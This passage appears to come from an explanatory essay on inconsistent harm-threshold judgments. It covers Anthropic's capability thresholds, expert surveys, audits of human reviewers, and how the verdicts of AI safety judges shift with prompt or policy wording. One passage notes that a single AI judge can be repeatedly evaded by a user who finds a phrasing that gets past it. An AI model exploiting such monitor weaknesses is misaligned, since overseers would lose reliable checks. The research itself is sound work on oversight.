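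Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences than it would have before. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under the current version, Anthropic promises measures such as comprehensive logs of internal AI development, and commits to delays only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

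External review of a heavily redacted risk report becomes compulsory once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, although a trust that helps oversee the company can request a review earlier. By interpreting the threshold strictly, Anthropic can therefore delay the review that might challenge its interpretation. METR's reviews of earlier reports show that Anthropic sometimes allows outside scrutiny before it has to.

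Developers can also change the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. An assessor applying the old wording to the same evidence could decide that the models do meet the threshold.

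### Sixteen answers to one question

For its earlier risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven chose "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, and five initially gave other answers. Two employees picked at random would have disagreed 46% of the time about whether it was unlikely, almost the same rate as the Basque professionals deciding whether to remove a child.

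Anthropic then contacted the five and reported that they had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of them never directly answered the question.

Following up only with these five could correct false alarms but not misses. If some of the eleven had mistakenly applied a harder threshold, nobody would have found out. METR also objected that the survey's wording might encourage low estimates, and that its lowest option covered 0 to 50%. An employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence.

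Unlike participants in a vignette study, who all judge the same file of evidence, the employees in this survey drew on their own experience of the model. The survey also covered only one model and asked one main question, so it can't separate level noise from pattern noise. Neither this survey nor METR's reviews had many assessors independently judge the same incident or the same capability evidence. The findings about social workers, doctors and police officers therefore apply here only by analogy, which gives good reason to expect disagreement but no way to estimate how much.

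### Who should set the thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about principles instead of particular cases. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD surveyed 166 people in autumn 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
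|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

Anthropic's research threshold falls short of these preferences because the company wrote the threshold, decides whether it has crossed it, and withholds much of the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it would probably be better for third parties to govern all the leading developers.

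The experts supported thresholds based on capabilities (averaging 1.13) and on the probability and severity of harm (1.07) more strongly than thresholds based on the computing power used in training (0.28). Computing power is much easier to check. SB 53 applies to developers who have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model, and two people with the same training records should agree on whether a developer has reached that number. But computing power is a poor proxy for danger, and most of the experts thought it should not be used alone to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

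The surveyed experts were less sure what should happen after a company crosses a threshold. A strict rule against releasing a system that exceeds a risk threshold received an average rating of 0, mainly because methods of estimating risk are unreliable. One of the most disputed questions in the survey was whether capability thresholds should determine if development pauses. Private-sector experts were less keen than others on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, with an average rating of 0.5 compared with 1.33 among the others.

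The respondents were interested enough in AI policy to answer a long questionnaire, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking about thresholds at all may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. The respondents also answered before the dispute over Anthropic's research. Experts who agree that outsiders should verify a threshold might still disagree about whether 1.97 meets a threshold of 2.

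## Ways to make threshold judgments more consistent

An organisation whose staff disagree about harm can give them feedback, better forms, colleagues to consult or an AI judge. These remedies work on different kinds of disagreement, so it makes sense to measure the disagreement first.

### A noise audit for AI safety reviewers

Suppose a company wants to audit 20 people who review flagged conversations. It starts by choosing about 50 past conversations and removing the users' names, but keeps the context that reviewers normally see. Many of the conversations should be borderline, because reviewers probably disagree most about those. But if the set contains a much larger share of dangerous conversations than reviewers usually see, the audit may shift the thresholds it is meant to measure.

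Using 50 conversations instead of 10 reduces the chance differences between reviewers' averages, which inflate the estimate of level noise, as they did in the Norwegian survey. If all reviewers were equally strict, level noise would appear to make up only about 2% of the squared noise with 50 conversations.

Each reviewer judges all the conversations alone, without seeing the classifier's score. They record how likely serious harm is and how severe it would be, and only then choose an action. At five minutes per conversation, this takes each person about four hours. Repeating ten of the conversations in a later session would show how consistent each reviewer is over time.

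The company then splits the noise in the probability scores into level noise and pattern noise. It also uses each reviewer's decisions to estimate the probability at which they start referring users to the police. Three reviewers might get these results:

| Reviewer | Average estimate of the chance of harm | Refers the user above |
|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 40% |
| Q | 45% | 40% |
| R | 30% | 60% |

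Q refers more users than P because Q thinks harm is more likely. R refers fewer than P because R wants to be surer before acting. Discussing the evidence might bring P's and Q's estimates closer together, but P and R need to agree on a threshold.

Nordmo and colleagues suggest telling each reviewer privately how their ratings compare with their peers', for example that they rate lower than 80% of their peers, and giving them a structured opportunity to reflect. They think measuring noise is fairly easy, and that persuading people to accept the results and change how they work is harder.

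After trying a remedy, the company repeats the audit with new conversations, since reviewers may remember the old ones. Ideally, it would first apply the remedy to a randomly chosen half of the team. Without a comparison group, it couldn't tell whether agreement rose because of the remedy or because the new conversations were easier.

The table shows what each remedy can be expected to reach.

| Remedy | Level noise | Pattern noise | An error everyone shares |
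|---|---|---|---|
| Private feedback on strictness | Can reduce it | Little effect | Can't correct it |
| A stated common threshold | Can reduce it | Little effect | Corrects a wrong threshold if the stated one is right |
| Examples with agreed answers | Can reduce it | Can reduce it for similar cases | Depends on the answers |
| Specific questions with a fixed scoring rule | Can reduce it | Can reduce it | Depends on the rule |
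| Averaging independent judgments | Reduces it | Reduces it | Can't correct it |
| One AI judge for every case | Removes differences between people | Removes differences between people | Replaces it with the model's own errors |

### Structured forms

Breaking a judgment into parts is a standard recommendation for reducing noise, but it made little difference for the Norwegian child welfare workers. Averaging each worker's ratings of separate concerns, instead of using one overall score, raised reliability only from 0.50 to 0.54. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.05 to 0.13, so there may have been no improvement.

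Nordmo and colleagues suspect that the separate questions were too vague. A worker asked to rate their concern about a parent's drinking still has to decide how much drinking is concerning. Averaging one person's answers also doesn't correct for how strict that person is in general. Level noise, which comes from these differences in strictness, made up 28.7% of the noise in the second survey, compared with 24.7% in the first.

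Dutch researchers have tested a tool called the LIRIK. Child protection professionals use it to work through a list of danger signs, risk factors and protective factors, then draw their own conclusion. In one study, 36 professionals judged 12 written cases with the LIRIK and 43 judged them without it. Agreement was poor to moderate in both groups, and the differences between the groups were small and inconsistent.

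The researchers also compared judgments about 370 real children with what the children's files showed six months later. Neither group predicted danger well, and using the LIRIK made no clear difference. Two of the four researchers had helped develop the tool, which makes the disappointing result more believable.

With the other tool, the ARIJ, professionals answer questions about individual risk factors, and a fixed formula calculates the risk from their answers. Researchers had professionals and students fill it in for written cases and then give their own overall judgment of the risk. The comparison is useful because both results came from the same people, who had answered the same questions. The table shows the reliability of each result, measured by AC2.

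| Group | Risk calculated by the formula | Rater's own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Family support professionals | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Child protection professionals | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Students, family support cases | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Students, child protection cases | 0.96 | 0.62 |

The formula seems to have helped a lot, because people who disagree about a few of the 23 risk factors can still reach the same overall risk rating. But it rated most cases as high risk, which raises agreement whether or not the tool is any good. When the researchers used only the factors that can change over time, reliability among the family support professionals fell to 0.39. People agreed almost perfectly about whether a child was under five (0.91 to 0.97) but hardly at all about whether a caregiver had a history of abusing a child (0.12 to 0.18).

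A fixed scoring rule also sets a threshold. In a separate part of the ARIJ, a professional answers yes or no to questions about eight immediate dangers, and the child is classified as in danger if any answer is yes. If the professional had a 5% chance of wrongly answering yes to each question, independently of the others, they would classify a child who faced none of the dangers as in danger 34% of the time.

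In another Dutch study, 74 practitioners using this part of the ARIJ agreed with panels of experts about only 14 of 24 cases. In six others, most practitioners considered the child in danger and the experts considered the child safe. The reverse happened once, and in the other three cases one group or the other reached no clear verdict. The experts weren't necessarily right, but a company that adopts a form with a similar rule could make its reviewers much more likely to act without deciding that they should.

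A plain checklist may do little to make judgments more consistent. In 2005, the health department in Seattle and King County changed its food safety code and gave inspectors a checklist for about half of the violations. A 2018 research brief from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, describes how Daniel Ho and two colleagues analysed 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors before and after the change, looking only at violations whose definitions had stayed the same. The checklist had no appreciable effect on how often inspectors cited these violations, but making a violation more prominent did.

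### Feedback from colleagues

The best evidence for any of these remedies comes from the same health department. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, reports an experiment in which a random half of the food inspectors took part in peer review for about four months. Once a week, each participant inspected restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. The pairs disagreed in 60% of inspections.

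Managers used these disagreements to decide what to teach at weekly meetings, where inspectors judged photographs from real kitchens and worked through confusing parts of the code. The department also wrote standards for common violations that inspectors had scored inconsistently. An AI company could do something similar with conversations that divided its reviewers.

Ho then analysed more than 28,000 inspections that people in both groups had carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations inspectors cited by 17% to 19% and seemed to reduce the differences between them. Ho and Becky Elias, who managed the food programme, write that the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, as we would expect if level noise had fallen.

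The trial can't show which part of the programme worked, since the inspectors got joint visits, discussions, training and written standards together. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that substantial variation between inspectors remained, and that they cited violations differently even when they agreed about the risk from the food, so some of the disagreement was about when to act.

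Inspectors' thresholds in King County later moved the other way, when the department began displaying safety ratings at restaurants. Inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although independent observers found no appreciable improvement in risky practices. Inspectors apparently became more reluctant to cite a violation once a restaurant could lose its rating over it. Reviewers at an AI company might react similarly if each confirmed flag began to count towards a permanent ban.

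Simply telling people how they rank takes fewer resources than peer review but has a weaker record. Ho and Sherman (2017), in *Managing Street-Level Arbitrariness*, reviewed research on improving officials' decisions and concluded that ranking feedback doesn't appear to work well. In one randomised trial, it lowered trainee health workers' exam scores, and in another, sales rose when managers stopped giving it. Some studies of private companies found benefits.

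These results may not apply to private feedback about strictness, because higher exam scores and sales are obviously better, but neither more nor less strictness is. Such feedback could also move reviewers away from the correct threshold. Suppose a company's policy calls for action at a 10% chance of harm, but most reviewers wait until 40%. The one person who follows the policy would learn that they are stricter than nearly all their colleagues, and might become more lenient. Feedback that compares reviewers with agreed answers would avoid this, provided that the company has agreed on them.

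Companies often rely on training new staff, but Ho and Sherman found virtually no systematic evidence about whether initial training works for public officials. Training practicing doctors improved their performance slightly, and worked best when it was interactive, lasted longer and involved small groups. The psychiatrists who agreed so little about chatbot responses had spent 90 minutes discussing the scales beforehand, so one calibration session is evidently not always enough.

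### Panels and averages

If reviewers judge a case independently, their average is more reliable than one person's score. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Suppose r is 0.269, which is towards the upper end of what the psychiatrists achieved. The average of three raters then has a reliability of 0.807 / 1.538, or 0.525. Eight raters would reach 0.746 and nine would reach 0.768, so a company that wanted at least 0.75 would need nine people to read every conversation.

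Each additional rater improves reliability less than the one before. In *Learning from errors*, a paper on medical students' reflections on safety, reliability is 0.56 with one rater, 0.72 with two and 0.79 with three. The researchers probably calculated the last two figures from the first, since they match the Spearman-Brown formula exactly.

A reliability of 0.75 means that a different panel of nine, drawn from the same pool of reviewers, would give similar scores, but both panels could be wrong. In the earlier example of three raters who scored cases ten points too high on average, the noise was 11.5 points. A single rater from such a pool would have a mean squared error of about 233. Averaging nine raters' scores would reduce it to about 115, but no number of raters could bring it below 100, because averaging doesn't remove the shared ten-point bias.

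The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent, which may be why real panels often do worse. Zegers, de Bruijne and colleagues (2009), in *The inter-rater agreement of retrospective assessments of adverse events does not improve*, studied Dutch doctors who looked for harm caused by medical care in patients' records. Two doctors read each record separately, then settled any disagreements by discussion. Before discussion, the two doctors in a pair agreed fairly well (kappa 0.64). By the formula, the kappa between two pairs should have been about 0.78, but it was only 0.25.

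That figure is uncertain because it comes from 119 records, but its whole 95% confidence interval (0.05 to 0.45) is below 0.64. Perhaps doctors who settled many disagreements together developed a shared standard that other pairs didn't know about. If so, a company that pairs the same two reviewers for months could see their agreement rise while the team as a whole stayed just as inconsistent. Choosing partners at random, as King County does, should make this less likely.

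*Reliability of the assessment of preventable adverse drug events* (2008) found slightly more agreement between group decisions than between individual ones. Kappa was 0.36 among ten doctors and pharmacists judging separately and 0.47 between two group decisions. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts a higher value, about 0.53, from averaging the judgments of just two independent people.

Discussion can change decisions. According to Ho and Elias, federal judges in Detroit met weekly in the 1960s to discuss their sentences, and one judge reported that the meetings affected about a third of his cases. But this doesn't show that the judges became more consistent. A company can combine discussion with averaging by recording each reviewer's score beforehand. It can then average the independent scores and check whether discussion moves people towards the loudest colleague's view.

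### One AI judge for every case

Replacing human reviewers with one AI model removes the differences between reviewers. According to research summarised in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), people weigh the same evidence differently and tend to become less consistent as they have more to consider. Language models are often more consistent at labelling. For example, the AI judges in the test of chatbots' responses to suicide risk nearly always repeated their own ratings.

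When a model judges harm, its threshold depends on its training and its prompt. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged six models' responses to 400 harmful requests under 12 different prompts, all of which defined harm in the same way. Depending on the prompt, it called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful.

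Much of this variation came from seemingly trivial differences in wording. Prompts with the same structure and style still differed by up to 20.1 percentage points for DeepSeek V3. One set of wordings, which included describing the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", consistently produced more verdicts of "harmful". On average, two prompts agreed with a kappa of 0.62, so rewriting a prompt may change a company's threshold about as much as hiring different reviewers would.

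The share of responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 points for copyright depending on the judge's prompt, but by no more than 5.4 points for any other category. That is partly reassuring for a company worried mainly about weapons or violence, but for chemical and biological requests the variation was 4.3 points around an average of 5.5%, so the choice of prompt could still greatly change how many dangerous responses the judge found. Harassment showed no variation because the judge found no harmful responses there under any prompt. Without human labels, Zhang could not tell which prompt was right.

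#### Rewording a policy and changing it

A good judge should change its verdicts when a company changes what its policy means, but not when the company only rewords it. Weng, Feng and Xie tested both in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026). They gave four small commercial models records of AI agents' actions and asked whether the actions were safe under a written policy. Three people had checked that the reworded policies meant the same as the original.

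Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, nearly always from unsafe to safe. Rewording the policy changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than running the same prompt again. Moving the exceptions to a section at the front was the most disruptive change for three of the four models.

In Weng and colleagues' figures, the judges' smallest reaction to a real change was more than three times the largest excess from rewording. This doesn't support their conclusion that the judges react to real and meaningless changes with "comparable strength". Still, 18% to 43% of the verdicts that changed after rewording were on unambiguous cases, so the instability isn't confined to cases where people would also disagree.

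They also tested a much larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, and found that rewording caused no more changes than rerunning the same prompt. This suggests that better models may largely solve the problem. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) offers similar evidence. Adding slang and other informal touches to a text changed about 12% of a Llama model's decisions and about 2% of a GPT model's. The study measured social bias, not safety, but its results may still be relevant because chatbot users also write informally.

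#### Consistently too strict or too lenient

A judge can be consistent and still apply the wrong threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes an AI judge that scored essays by people learning English. When its score differed from that of trained human raters, it was lower 99.5% of the time. In principle, adding a fixed amount to its scores could correct much of this difference, as it could for a strict human rater. A company would need human judgments of the same cases to discover the difference.

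When the same judge assessed the accuracy of long answers, it matched the human label exactly on 46.3% of the pairs that divided the raters, but on only 17.4% of the pairs where they were unanimous. Only 23 pairs were unanimous, so the 17.4% figure is imprecise. Still, the result suggests that a company can't rely on sending human reviewers only the cases that divide people and trusting the AI judge with the rest.

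Models also differ in what they classify as unsafe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Claude Haiku rated most responses in one category unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. Other judges rated fewer of them unsafe. Switching to a new judge model could therefore change a company's threshold even if its policy stays the same.

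Some common checks would miss a change that raises every score by the same amount, even if many more texts then cross the cut-off. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) supports the robustness of its AI judge by showing that scores before and after a change of prompt were correlated. But such a shift doesn't affect correlation or the versions of the ICC that measure only consistency. A better check is to keep a fixed set of conversations with agreed answers, run the judge on them whenever the prompt or model changes, and compare the misses and false alarms.

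A single judge also repeats its mistakes. If one human reviewer in five would miss a certain kind of threat, the other four might still catch it in the conversations they review. If the only AI judge misses it, it will probably miss it in every conversation, and a user who finds a phrasing that gets past the judge can keep using it.

### Consistency and discretion

Many professionals object to being standardised, partly because rules can't cover every family or conversation. A social worker may notice that a child goes quiet when her stepfather enters the room, which isn't on any form. A reviewer may recognise an apparent violent threat as a line from a song. The Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG, 2025) summarises research on frontline staff and recommends treating discretion as professional judgment that goes beyond following rules.

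Ho and Sherman cite evidence that sentencing rules reduced differences between judges, but also that overly complex rules can increase differences between officials. When a rulebook is long enough, people may disagree about which rule applies.

Nordmo and colleagues argue that people may reject useful remedies for noise because only the remedies' drawbacks are visible. Staff notice a new form or training course immediately, but nobody sees the noise, because a family rarely learns what another social worker would have decided. Nordmo and colleagues leave open whether the strict or the lenient workers should change.

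Neither lenient nor strict judges are right by default. Peer review made lenient food inspectors stricter, which may well have protected diners. In Pittsburgh, the physicians who hospitalised patients most readily seem to have harmed some of them. Moving everyone to the team's average would assume that the average is right.

The best response to both problems is for the organisation to state openly how bad it considers a miss compared with a false alarm, and to let its staff judge the facts. Suppose P, Q and R's employer decides that a missed attack is nine times as bad as a needless referral. Under the cost formula, its reviewers should refer a user when the chance of harm reaches 10%. P and Q currently wait for 40%. R waits for 60%, which would make sense only if a needless referral were worse than a missed attack. All three should therefore lower their thresholds, including P and Q, who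 had looked strict.

Reviewers would still use their discretion where it is needed, in estimating how likely harm is. The reviewer who recognises the song lyric can give the threat a very low probability. Q would still refer more users than P and R because Q's estimates are higher, but the company would now know that the remaining disagreement is about evidence. It could compare the reviewers' reasons and, where outcomes are available, check whose estimates were closer.

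Reviewers can still get around this division by adjusting their estimates to get the outcome they want. A reviewer who thinks the 10% threshold is too low can score a worrying conversation at 9%, and one who wants to call the police can score a harmless one at 11%. The company could look for a suspicious number of scores just above or below the threshold. It could also ask for the estimate before telling reviewers what action follows, though experienced staff would soon work out the rule.

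One ratio may not suit every case. A needless police visit could be far more dangerous for some users than for others, and a threat against a school is worse than one against a parked car. The company can set different ratios for different harms, but it can't list every circumstance in advance. Reviewers therefore need a way to depart from the threshold, with a written reason and a second person's independent judgment. If reviewers often give the same reason, the policy should probably cover that case.

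Companies should also recognize that the cases people disagree about aren't necessarily the ones where discretion matters most. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of an AI moderation model tested on 142,658 online comments, separates disagreement among raters from the risk of a harmful decision. For example, reviewers might split evenly over a mild insult even though neither decision would do much harm. If they all agree that a threat is probably empty, even a small chance that they're wrong can justify another look.

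Stating a ratio is uncomfortable because a company that publishes one admits that it will knowingly leave some dangerous users unreported and send the police to many harmless ones. But its reviewers already make this trade-off whenever they dismiss or refer a case, and without a stated ratio, each reviewer makes it differently.
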